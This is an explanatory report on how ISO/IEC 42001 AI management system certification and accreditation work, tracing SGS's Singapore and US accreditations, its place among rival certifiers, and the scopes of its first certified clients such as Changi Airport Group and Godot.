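# SGS and ISO/IEC 42001: its accreditation to certify AI management systems and its first certificates

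## How AI management systems are certified and how certifiers are accredited

SGS is a Swiss company that tests products, inspects goods and certifies organizations against international standards. One of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and sets requirements for how an organization governs artificial intelligence. SGS audits against it under accreditations from Singapore and the United States.

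An AI management system (AIMS) is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments, controls and reviews by which an organization governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write the requirements for these systems, ISO/IEC 42001, but do not issue certificates. An organization that wants a certificate builds its management system to those requirements and audits it internally. A certification body such as SGS then audits the system to check whether it meets the standard. An accreditation body, often a national authority, checks whether the certification body's auditors are competent and its decisions impartial. It uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general requirements for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI.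 Accreditation bodies are themselves assessed only by one another, against ISO/IEC 17011.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) applies to organizations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same numbers and titles as those in other ISO management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A company that already runs one of those systems can therefore extend it to cover AI.

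Under clause 4, the organization determines whether it produces, provides or uses AI, who the interested parties are, and what the management system covers. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 7 deals with resources, staff competence and documents.

Most of the AI-specific requirements are in clause 6, on planning, and clause 8, on operation. The organization sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses its AI risks against them and decides how to treat each one. It also carries out an AI system impact assessment, which ISO defines as a "formal, documented process" for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. For example, the impact assessment should identify harm that a hiring tool might cause to the applicants it rejects, even if the tool poses little financial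 risk to its vendor.

To treat its risks, the organization draws on Annex A, a reference list of controls covering matters such as data, human oversight and suppliers. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. The organization does not have to adopt them all. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, including any of its own, and justifies what it has included and left out.

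Clause 9 requires internal audits and a management review, in which top management examines how the system is performing. Clause 10 requires the organization to correct failures and remove their causes. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks clauses 4 to 10 into separately checkable obligations and derives 159 audit questions from them.

The standard sets no maximum error rate or fairness threshold. Dhiman points out that what counts as an unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate and tolerate quite different risks.

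### From application to certificate

ISO sells the two standards that govern the audit, but much of their text is publicly available in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, an April 2026 checklist from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB).

An organization first applies to a certification body, stating the scope it wants, meaning the activities, systems and sites that the certificate will cover. It also discloses its outsourced processes and any consultants who helped build the management system. The certification body considers whether it is competent to do the work, and must give reasons if it declines the application. The scope may cover a single division, but the certification body must make sure that it includes all the significant processes and risks related to the AI in question.

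Before the audit, the certifier asks the client whether any records, source code or raw data are off limits to its auditors. If it cannot audit adequately without them, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants access.

In stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents. They study the design of the system, judge whether the client is ready for stage 2 and write a report, which the certification body reviews before proceeding. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch processes and examine records, always by sample, to establish whether the system is effective and whether the organization follows its own policies and procedures.

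When a client doesn't meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity against that requirement, with the evidence. They may not suggest a remedy, since certifiers may not act as consultants to the clients they certify. If a nonconformity is major, meaning that it puts the system's intended results in doubt, the certifier must verify that it has been corrected before granting a certificate. If it is minor, the certifier only needs to accept the client's plan for correcting it. If the certifier can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months after stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

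The auditors recommend whether to grant certification, and someone who took no part in the audit makes the decision. The certificate names the organization, the standard, the scope and the expiry date. ISO/IEC 42006 adds the version of the statement of applicability on which the certificate is based and a notice that the certificate does not entitle the holder to label products, processes or services.

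A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier audits the client at least once each calendar year, the first time within twelve months of the certification decision, and conducts a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but each covers the client's internal audits and management review, its handling of complaints, its response to earlier nonconformities and its use of the certification mark. If a client refuses these audits or persistently fails to meet the requirements, the certifier must suspend the certificate. If the client does not fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

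### How an accreditation body checks the certifier

In Singapore, assessors review a certifier's documents, visit its office and watch its auditors at work on a client's premises, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's page *Management System Certification Bodies*. The witnessed audits are probably the most informative part, because assessors can see whether the auditors know what to ask a machine-learning team rather than just read how the certifier means to work. Assessors can witness only some audits, however, so they accredit the certifier for its general competence and don't examine most of its individual certificates.

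In the document review, the Indian checklist requires the certifier to enter which of its procedures meets each clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, and an assessor marks each clause yes or no and adds comments. The US-based ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) also uses the AI-specific ISO/IEC 42006. Its programme page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, lists that standard among the accreditation requirements, along with ISO/IEC 42001 and ANAB's own Accreditation Rule 59.

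ISO/IEC 42006 is a recent addition. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025, some months after SGS had announced its first accreditations. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires competent auditors in general terms, and the newer standard spells out what that means for AI. NABCB gives the criteria in detail. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years in a full-time IT or data protection job, and a year or more of work involving AI
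- 24 hours of training that includes AIMS audits and audit management
- recent auditing experience, amounting to ten audit days or three management system audits within the past five years

One year of experience with AI is not much for someone judging how a company governs it. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the audit team as a whole to know all the Annex A controls, understand the relevant AI techniques and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. A team leader should have trained under an auditor who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few auditors had done that many in 2025, so information security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

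The other large addition concerns audit time. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on how many days an audit must take, and certifiers may divide those days among a team but may not cut the total. The starting point is the number of people who work with AI, which can be far smaller than the total workforce. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an American accounting firm, gives figures that it attributes to the standard:

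| People working with AI | AI user, developer or provider | AI producer | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 auditor days | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

For a company with 40 such people that both produces and uses AI, the initial audit would start from 11.5 auditor days, or just under six days for two auditors. A surveillance audit takes about a third as long, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, so each yearly visit would take roughly four auditor days. The initial audit and two surveillance visits would total about 19 auditor days. Certifiers then adjust the base figure. Ireland's standards body, NSAI, applies percentage modifiers for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and third-party arrangements. A 20 percent increase, for example, would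 bring the initial audit to 13.8 auditor days.

### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

An accredited certificate is one that a certification body issues within the scope of its accreditation for that standard. A certifier with a long record in quality management therefore still needs a separate accreditation for AI management systems. SAC, for example, began accrediting certifiers of quality management systems in 1996 and has since opened separate programmes for about twenty other subjects, including AI management systems in 2025.

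Accreditation is common among certifiers but generally voluntary, although Dhiman describes ISO/IEC 42001 certification as the work of accredited bodies. An unaccredited certifier can issue a legitimate certificate after a careful audit. Unaccredited certificates are hard to avoid when a standard is new, because accreditation bodies need time to set up a programme, as the date of the Singaporean one suggests, and they cannot witness an audit until the certifier has a client.

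If a certificate is unaccredited, no accreditation body has confirmed that the auditors were qualified to audit AI management systems, that they spent enough days on the audit, or that someone else made the certification decision. A buyer can look for an accreditation body's symbol on the certificate and confirm with that body that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires certifiers to tell anyone who asks whether a given certificate is valid and what its scope is, with exceptions for reasons such as security.

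### Recognition across borders

Accreditation bodies recognize one another's work so that a certificate from one country is accepted in another. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement for management system certificates. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* reports that a new organization, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over from the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories on 1 January 2026. Regional groups still support peer evaluations, and IAF (2026) told users that the old marks would stay valid during the transition. SAC is a full member of Global ACI.

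It is less clear how far recognition extends to ISO/IEC 42001. The IAF recognized certificates at two levels. At the upper level, they counted as "equally reliable" because the certifiers all worked to ISO/IEC 17021-1. At the lower level, they counted as "equivalent" because the certified systems also met the same standard. IAF's *Scopes*, the last list under the old arrangement, includes quality, environmental and information security management at the lower level but does not include ISO/IEC 42001. An accredited AI certificate could therefore count at most as "equally reliable". SAC describes its recognition under that arrangement as being for quality management systems.

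Global ACI may have widened the list since. The United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, refers certifiers to Global ACI's website for the scope of its own recognition, and allows them to use the old recognition mark only for activities within that scope. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) recommends that contracts and regulations include a clause requiring recognized accreditation "for the relevant standard and scope", and it is sensible for buyers to ask for this too.

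Certifiers act as if they need accreditation from more than one country. The British certifier BSI (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had added an American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to its British and Dutch ones. This may be only because customers prefer a mark they know.

### What a certificate proves

A valid accredited certificate is good evidence that qualified outside auditors examined how an organization governs AI, within a stated scope, and found that it met ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors base their findings on samples, and their reports must include a disclaimer saying so. They assess the organization's process and do not certify that any one AI system is safe, fair or accurate. According to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which NABCB reproduces, such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

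Surve and colleagues tried to measure the gap between conformity and stronger assurance, using an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. Almost 90 percent of the audit items conformed to the standard, but only 34 percent of the conforming items reached the study's "High-assurance" category. These figures are not evidence about real certificate holders, because the company is fictitious and the researchers devised the rating scale themselves (other versions of it gave between 22 and 46 percent). They do illustrate how a practice can satisfy an auditor and still be too immature for the risk it is meant to control.

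Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the matching legal requirements once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the legal duty remains, but the burden of evidence shifts. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status. The European standards body CEN adopted it unchanged as a European Standard in March 2026, but adoption alone does not create the presumption. By Dhiman's account, the harmonised standards for the Act had yet to appear in mid-2026. Until they do, certification and legal conformity remain separate.

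Part of the obstacle is that the Act regulates individual AI systems according to their purpose. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes assessing an organization's management from assessing a product. European standardizers are drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act, prEN 18286, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes as central to the planned set of standards. Dhiman calls it "a category error with liability consequences" to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with the Act. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

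## How SGS obtained its accreditations in Singapore and the United States

SGS holds two accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, one from the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) and one from ANAB in the United States. It announced the SAC accreditation in February 2025 and the ANAB accreditation in April 2025. SGS did not say when either body granted the accreditation or which of its subsidiaries holds it, although accreditation normally belongs to a particular legal entity within a corporate group.

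### Singapore

The Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) opened its accreditation programme for AI management systems on 17 February 2025. SAC's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* invited certifiers to apply through its online portal. SAC would assess them against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006. Four days later, SGS's *Confirming Changi Airport's Dedication to Safe and Secure AI* (2025) announced the company's first accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which it had issued to Changi Airport Group under SAC accreditation.

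Four days is too short for the document review, office visit and witnessed audit that SAC requires. For comparison, Italy's accreditation body, Accredia, publishes the length of its ISO/IEC 42001 assessment in *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026). A certifier already accredited for other management systems needs one person-day of document review, two person-days of assessment at its office and one witnessed audit. A certifier with no accreditation needs four person-days at the office. The review and office visit might just fit into a working week, but the witnessed audit, SAC's approval and SGS's own decision on Changi would have to fit into the same week.

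SGS therefore almost certainly started before the programme formally opened. Accreditation bodies often pilot a new programme with a few certifiers. Accredia ran several pilots before ISO/IEC 42006 was final, and Britain's UKAS assessed BSI both during a pilot and after it. SAC may have done the same with SGS, but neither mentioned a pilot when they announced the programme and the certificate.

An early start would also explain how Changi could have a certificate so soon. SGS may have audited the airport company while SAC's assessors watched, then issued the certificate once SGS was accredited. Or it may have finished the audit earlier and converted an unaccredited certificate into an accredited one, as the American certifier A-LIGN did for its first clients in 2024.

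The accredited SGS company is probably SGS International Certification Services Singapore Pte Ltd, which the Singapore Accreditation Council (2019) named among its accredited certifiers for occupational safety and health management. SAC's *CAB Status Update* gives the name, certificate number and date of each new accreditation, but its list goes back only to July 2026. The only SGS entry on that list is for a different subsidiary, SGS Testing & Control Services Singapore Pte Ltd, which runs a mechanical testing laboratory. A client can confirm which company is accredited by asking SGS for its SAC accreditation certificate.

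Since SGS's announcement, the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), a regional group of accreditation bodies, has extended its mutual recognition arrangement to AI management systems. India's accreditation body joined that part of the arrangement on 12 August 2025, according to APAC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) Certificate* (2025). Certificates like Changi's may not benefit, since SAC mentions recognition only for quality management.

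### The United States

ANAB opened its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation programme in January 2024, thirteen months before SAC started its own. By the time ANAB described the programme on its blog, fifteen certifiers had applied and a few were close to finishing. The American audit firm Schellman was the first to gain accreditation, in September 2024. SGS announced its own accreditation on 29 April 2025 in *New ANSI ANAB Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001* (2025).

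SGS did not say when it applied, so it is unclear whether it applied late or waited a long time. ControlCase Assessments applied to ANAB for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation on 31 March 2025 and was still listed as an applicant in late September 2026. The other three applicants on the list, ARES International Certification of Taiwan, CBIZ Security & Compliance and TÜV SÜD America, had applied between November 2025 and March 2026.

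In a group press release dated 12 May, SGS (2025) linked the same accreditation to its financial targets. It wants annual revenue from "digital trust" services, which include AI, cybersecurity and data privacy, to be CHF 200 million higher in 2027 than in 2023. The April announcement gives a more practical reason for going to ANAB. SGS already had ANAB accreditation for quality, environmental and information security management, and a client with one of those certificates can more easily add an AI certificate under the same accreditation body.

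Neither announcement names the accredited company, whereas DEKRA (2025), a German testing company, named DEKRA Certification, Inc. when it announced its ANAB accreditation. ANAB keeps an online directory of the certifiers it accredits for each standard, where readers can check SGS's entry. ANAB's list of suspensions shows that SGS's accreditations for two aerospace quality standards were voluntarily suspended from August to November 2024, but it shows no SGS suspension for ISO/IEC 42001.

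ANAB's programme page does not give the text of Accreditation Rule 59 or show how it stood in April 2025, so what SGS had to prove is harder to establish. ISO/IEC 42006 was not yet final, so ANAB may have used a draft, as SAC did, or written its own competence requirements into the rule.

### Moving to the final ISO/IEC 42006

The draft that SAC used in Singapore probably differed little from the final standard, because a final draft normally changes only in wording before publication. In the American case, the size of the difference depends on Rule 59.

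Canada is the best-documented example of how an accreditation body handled the change. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how the Standards Council of Canada began a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. In one part, the council tried assessing an organization's management system against the draft. In the other, it reviewed individual AI products and services to see how management controls connected to evidence about the products. The council then accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, on the basis of the draft ISO/IEC 42006. After ISO published the final text, MHM Advisory had to move to it, while new applicants had to meet the final requirements from the start.

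The Canadian pilot led the council to tighten its expectations for evidence and to clarify what auditors must know. It also exposed a limit in ISO/IEC 42001 itself, which rules for certifiers cannot remove. Sartoretto reports that the standard is deliberately general and that, in higher-risk settings, it should be combined with sector schemes that add testable criteria. SGS mentions no such scheme in either announcement.

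SAC promised at the launch to update its criteria once ISO/IEC 42006 was out, but it set no deadline for certifiers it had already accredited. ANAB's list of requirements gives no transition date either. When ISO revised ISO/IEC 27006, the corresponding standard for information security certifiers, in 2011, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) allowed eighteen months from publication for the transition, according to its *Transition Period for ISO/IEC 27006* (2012). The same allowance for ISO/IEC 42006 would run until January 2027, but this is only a rough guide because the AI standard was new rather than revised and the IAF has since closed.

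The final standard asks for more than a change of reference number. Accredia, which now requires it, has told certifiers what it expects to see:

- Course certificates are not enough to prove an auditor's technical knowledge. The certifier must show that the syllabus was adequate and check the result with tests or simulated audits.
- Experience with AI has to be recent and continuous, and relevant to current technologies such as machine learning and computer vision.
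- The audit team must suit the client's line of business.

The certifier must also submit the CVs of its auditors and of the people who review applications and make certification decisions. After that, Accredia visits the certifier's office every year and watches at least one more audit during each accreditation cycle. If SAC and ANAB work similarly, they will have had at least one chance to examine SGS since the final text appeared. SGS's service page, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, still advertised both accreditations in August 2026. This is consistent with a successful transition but does not prove one, because the deadline may not have passed.

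### SGS's place among the certifiers

SGS was accredited early, but after several other certifiers. Schellman (2024) announced its ANAB accreditation on 24 September 2024, and A-LIGN (2024), another American compliance firm, followed on 23 October. On 9 December, BSI (2024) announced accreditation by the Dutch body RvA. DNV, a Norwegian certifier, also obtained RvA accreditation. Its announcement is undated but appears to come from the same month.

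These certifiers had accredited clients before SGS did. On 9 October 2024 the compliance software company TrustCloud (2024) announced that its customer Evisort, which makes contract management software, had received an accredited certificate from Schellman. That was more than four months before SGS announced Changi's certificate. A-LIGN had certified the AI video company Synthesia in September, before announcing its own accreditation. In October it said that Synthesia, another client called Suzy and others would now have accredited certification, but it did not explain how it had upgraded their certificates. DNV's first accredited client was Cognizant, a large IT services company.

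BSI certified its first client, KPMG Australia, in November 2024, a month before it announced its accreditation. The certificate may have been unaccredited at first, or RvA may have granted the accreditation some weeks before BSI announced it. The order in which certifiers were accredited is uncertain for the same reason, since some may have waited longer than others to announce their accreditation.

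The later accreditation of Bureau Veritas, a French rival of SGS, has a complete public record. Accredia's *Delibera del Comitato Settoriale di Accreditamento Certificazione e Ispezione* (2026) records a committee decision of 13 July 2026 to extend Bureau Veritas's accreditation to ISO/IEC 42001, and names the Italian branch of Bureau Veritas Certification Holding SAS as the accredited company. Bureau Veritas announced the decision the same day in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

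By then the German certifier DQS (2026) had joined the ANAB list, and BSI had added British and American accreditations to its Dutch one. BSI (2025) announced the British accreditation in November 2025, and the American one followed in March 2026.

| Announced | Certifier | Accreditation body |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2024 | Schellman | ANAB (United States) |
| 23 October 2024 | A-LIGN | ANAB |
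| 9 December 2024 | BSI | RvA (Netherlands) |
| Undated, probably December 2024 | DNV | RvA |
| 21 February 2025 | SGS (with its first accredited certificate) | SAC (Singapore) |
| 29 April 2025 | SGS | ANAB |
| 30 September 2025 | MHM Advisory, reported by Sartoretto | Standards Council of Canada |
| 4 November 2025 | DEKRA | ANAB |
| 17 November 2025 | BSI | UKAS (United Kingdom) |
| 26 February 2026 | DQS | ANAB |
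| 10 March 2026 | BSI | ANAB |
| 13 July 2026 | Bureau Veritas | Accredia (Italy) |

The table is incomplete, and three more certifiers can't be placed in it because their announcements are undated. Perry Johnson Registrars has accreditation from ANAB. Intertek SAI Global was the first certifier to obtain it from JASANZ, the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand. The Italian certifier CSQA issued Italy's first certificate under Accredia's accreditation, to SMI Group.

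Among the large international testing and certification companies, SGS was accredited after BSI and probably DNV, but well before DEKRA and Bureau Veritas. It appears to have been the first to use Singapore's programme, because it announced a certificate so soon after the programme opened, although SAC's launch notice does not name any accredited certifier.

### SGS's British accreditation does not cover AI

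SGS has a large accredited certification business in the United Kingdom, but its British accreditation does not extend to ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for SGS United Kingdom Limited, dated 13 November 2026, lists ten kinds of management system:

- quality
- medical devices
- environment
- food safety
- business continuity
- information security
- privacy
- health and safety
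- energy
- asset management

Issue 214 of the schedule already includes the 2026 edition of the environmental standard and the 2025 edition of the privacy standard, so an outdated list does not explain the absence of ISO/IEC 42001. Either SGS United Kingdom has not applied for that accreditation, or UKAS has not yet finished assessing its application.

British organizations can still get an accredited AI certificate from SGS, because an accreditation is not normally limited to the country where it was granted. UKAS, for example, accredits SGS United Kingdom to certify clients in any country, apart from exceptions marked on the schedule, and lists SGS offices from Brazil to Thailand that take part in the work. An SGS company accredited by ANAB can serve British clients in the same way. Local staff may handle the client or carry out the audit, but the accredited company remains responsible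 to ANAB for the certification decision.

SGS certified Brookcourt Solutions, a British cybersecurity company, to ISO/IEC 42001 in June 2025. SGS's *Brookcourt Solutions Receives One of the UK's First ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management* (2025) identifies the certificate as ANAB-accredited. UKAS did not grant its first accreditation for the standard, to BSI, until five months later, so no UKAS-accredited certificate was available to Brookcourt at the time.

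An ANAB-accredited certificate from SGS should now satisfy a British contract that asks for accredited certification in general, provided the buyer accepts ANAB's accreditation for AI management systems. If the contract names UKAS, SGS can't supply the certificate, and the client has to go to BSI or another certifier that UKAS has accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

For other standards, SGS avoids the problem by holding several accreditations. In July 2025 it added ANAB accreditation for health and safety management while keeping those from UKAS and the Swiss accreditation body, SAS. A company vice president said in SGS's *Achieving ANAB Accreditation for ISO 45001* (2025) that this lets clients get accredited certification "wherever required". SGS has not announced a comparable set for AI. In August 2026 its service page for ISO/IEC 42001 listed only ANAB and SAC. By then, BSI had three accreditations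 for the standard.

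## The first organizations SGS certified

SGS and its clients have named at least fifteen organizations that SGS has certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Most of the dates below are announcement dates.

| Date | Organization | Country | Scope | Version of the standard | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2023 | AI Clearing | Poland and United States | Exact scope unknown; tracks construction progress | Final draft, later the published standard | None when issued |
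| 11 July 2024 | OrionStar Robotics | China | Exact scope unknown; AI that supports robots | Published | None when issued |
| August or September 2024 | Span | Croatia | Exact scope unknown; custom AI development | Published | None when issued |
| 17 December 2024 | Xayn (now Noxtua) | Germany | Exact scope unknown; legal AI | Published | None when issued |
| 21 February 2025 | Changi Airport Group | Singapore | Five commercial and passenger applications | Published | SAC |
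| 17 April 2025 | Godot | Japan | AI for behavioural analytics and user engagement | Published | ANAB |
| 13 June 2025 | Brookcourt Solutions | United Kingdom | Unknown | Published | ANAB |
| 30 October 2025 | top.legal | Unknown (Europe) | Exact scope unknown; contract software | Published | ANAB |
| 15 December 2025 | KPMG in India | India | Gurugram and Noida offices; AI systems unknown | Published | Unknown |
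| By 27 March 2026 | JANUS Services and DYXnet | Hong Kong | Unknown | Published | Unknown |
| 20 May 2026 | Sorsix | North Macedonia | AI features of the Pinga health platform | Published | Unknown |
| 20 May 2026 | VEKIN | Thailand | AI systems unknown | Published | Unknown |
| June 2026 | ECIJA Abogados | Spain | Unknown | Published | Unknown |
| 26 June 2026 | Cedars Digital | Singapore | Unknown | Published | Unknown |

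SGS called Changi's certificate its first accredited one, so the four it issued earlier must have been unaccredited at the time. The later certificates marked "unknown" may well be accredited, because SGS held two accreditations by then.

### AI Clearing

AI Clearing's software tracks work on large construction sites, such as solar farms and railways, and compares it with the design, budget and schedule. RealtyBizNews gives the company's headquarters as Austin, Texas, while SGS lists the company under both Poland and the United States. SGS (2023) announced the company's certificate during an AI conference in Amsterdam, about two months before ISO published the standard.

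SGS writes in its case study of AI Clearing that the audit process took six months and that it issued the certificate shortly after the final draft of the standard was released. If both are right, the audit probably began against an earlier draft, unless the six months include work done after that certificate. Once the standard was published, SGS carried out a follow-up assessment and certified AI Clearing against it. The case study doesn't include the date of the follow-up or what the auditors rechecked. If only the wording had changed since the final draft, as is usual, they may not have needed much new evidence.

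AI Clearing ran its AI management system together with its existing systems for quality, information security, and health and safety. Its chief executive, Michael Mazur, counted this among the strengths the audit revealed, along with the company's documentation and its competence in AI development. He also said the certificate proved that its AI models were "trustworthy and thoroughly verified before release". However, an audit of this kind examines how a company verifies its models rather than the models themselves.

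AI Clearing still held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2025, according to SGS's *World's First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management* (2025). The certificate's usual three-year term would have ended in October 2026, or later if the follow-up assessment started a new term. SGS also certified the company's data quality management under ISO/IEC 5259-3, after auditors reviewed how it acquires and labels data and whether it can trace its datasets.

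### OrionStar, Span and Xayn

SGS's first certificate in Asia went to OrionStar Robotics, a Chinese robot maker. OrionStar (2024) dates the award to 11 July 2024, and SGS published *Issuing China's First ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2024) on 24 July. Neither company gave the certificate's exact scope. Michal Cichocki (2025), SGS's product manager for AI, later described the certified activity in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification and AI Security* as an AI system that supports robots and is based on a large language model. That could mean only the software a robot uses to talk to people, or it could also include the software that controls its movements.

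Span is a Croatian IT company with more than 850 employees. Its *Annual Report 2024* dates its certification to August in one place and September in two others, perhaps because the audit ended in August and the certificate arrived in September. The report does not name the certifier, but Cichocki lists Span among SGS's clients, for the development of custom AI solutions. Span says its management system covers generative and predictive AI, from development to monitoring. The certificate covers only how Span works, so a customer that runs a system built by Span would still need its own.

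Xayn, a Berlin company since renamed Noxtua after its legal AI product, announced its certificate in December 2024. SGS announced it almost six months later, in *Xayn is the First German Company to Receive ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025). Xayn (2024) reported that the SGS auditor, Nina Ugrinoska, praised the company's documentation and noted that its chief executive had attended the whole audit.

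Xayn seems to have prepared quickly. Modulos' *Fast-tracking ISO 42001 Certification for Xayn* (2025) reports that Xayn was ready for its audit in four weeks, half the time it would otherwise have needed. But Modulos sells the governance software Xayn used, and Xayn had already written much of its documentation. The four weeks also exclude the audit itself, so they aren't comparable with AI Clearing's six months.

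### What Changi's certificate covers

Changi Airport Group's certificate has the clearest scope of any on the list. It covers the development and deployment of five applications, which SGS describes individually:

- **Customer lifetime value** forecasts the total revenue that a customer will bring in, based on past transactions.
- **Product recommender** chooses offers for a customer according to purchases and preferences.
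- **Propensity prediction** estimates how likely a potential customer is to buy a certain kind of product or take some other action.
- **Generative AI search** uses generative AI to improve the search engine.
- **Passenger transfer estimation** uses machine learning to estimate the number of transferring passengers.

The certificate implies that Changi had a working management system for these five applications in early 2025 and that SGS found it met the standard. For example, Changi must have had a process for assessing how the recommender could affect the customers whose purchases it analyzes. Auditors check samples, so they may have examined some applications more closely than others.

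None of the five screens baggage, checks travellers' identities or directs aircraft. If Changi uses AI for any of these, the certificate is not evidence of how well it governs that AI. Leaving those uses out is not evidence of poor governance either, since an organization can reasonably start with a few systems and add others later. Changi's AI policy and staff training may well benefit its other AI projects, but the auditors had no reason to check whether they do.

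The certificate also applies only to Changi Airport Group, not to the airlines, shops and government agencies that run their own AI at the airport. If the group launches a sixth application, SGS will have to extend the scope before the group can present that application as covered. The scope may have changed since the 2025 announcement, so anyone relying on the certificate should read the current version.

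### Godot and Brookcourt

Godot, a Japanese startup founded in 2022, makes AI that helps organizations influence people's behaviour, for example by helping a municipality persuade residents to attend health check-ups. SGS (2025) announced Godot's certificate on 17 April 2025 without mentioning accreditation. It announced its own accreditation by ANAB on 29 April. SGS called Godot's certification "accredited and observed" by ANAB in *Presenting Japan's First Ever ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025), published that July. "Observed" suggests that ANAB's assessors watched the audit, possibly as part of their assessment of SGS.

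Godot's scope covers AI systems for behavioural analytics and "adaptive user engagement", from design to optimization. The scope describes a kind of system, so a new Godot product could fall within it without rewording. But outsiders can't tell which products the auditors examined, though they can for Changi.

The company took about six months to get certified. Its co-founder and chief technology officer, Go Suzui, described its risk assessment process in a Japanese talk, *AIMSを通じたAIガバナンスの「実装」* (鈴井, 2026). The team considers what could go wrong at each stage of development, such as biased training data, personal information left in by faulty masking, or a client using the finished system in an unintended way. It then goes through its AI assets one by one to catch any risks it missed.

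Godot also traces the possible consequences of a single mistake. Someone might carelessly enter personal data into a system, the data might leak, and repeated leaks might turn the public against generative AI. The team scores each risk for likelihood and impact and acts on those that reach a threshold it set in advance. For subjects outside its expertise, it draws on Japanese government guidelines, MIT's AI Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database.

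All this takes a lot of work, especially as Godot combines several AI models in one product, so the company uses AI to help identify risks, rate them and propose countermeasures. People check the results before moving on. Suzui expects this to reduce both missed risks and the workload. Whether fewer risks are missed depends on how carefully people check, since a reviewer who only reads the AI's list won't notice what is missing from it. New staff learn about the standard, AI risks and past incidents before taking separate courses for engineers or business staff. Suzui reports that employees now recognize and handle risks more independently, but he gives no measurements.

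SGS audited the AI development practices, governance processes and risk management of Brookcourt Solutions, the British cybersecurity company, but did not specify which AI systems the certificate covers. Xcina Consulting, an advisory firm owned by Brookcourt's parent company, Shearwater Group, led Brookcourt's preparation. This does not break the rule against certifiers advising their own clients, because Xcina is separate from SGS. Shearwater has a commercial interest in the result, and its chief executive used the announcement to recommend Xcina to other organizations.

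### Later certificates

SGS issued another ANAB-accredited certificate to top.legal, which makes AI contract software, according to *Certifying the First AI Contract Platform Against ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe* (2025). In December 2025, SGS certified KPMG in India, but only its offices in Gurugram and Noida. KPMG has offices in nineteen Indian cities, according to SGS's *KPMG in India receives ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management*, so a client served from Mumbai can't assume the certificate covers the work. SGS did not name the AI systems used at the two certified offices.

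Sorsix's certificate covers the AI features in the clinical workflows of Pinga, a health platform. SGS's *Sorsix Achieves a Double First with ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) lists voice recognition, report dictation, document processing and the automation of care pathways among Pinga's AI features. National health systems in North Macedonia and Serbia also run on Pinga, but SGS does not specify which deployments its auditors sampled.

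VEKIN, an AI company, was SGS's first client for the standard in Thailand. According to SGS's *VEKIN Achieves ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Certification* (2026), the certification covers AI policies, risk and impact assessments, transparency controls, data management and human oversight. These are parts of a management system, and the list doesn't show which VEKIN products are in scope.

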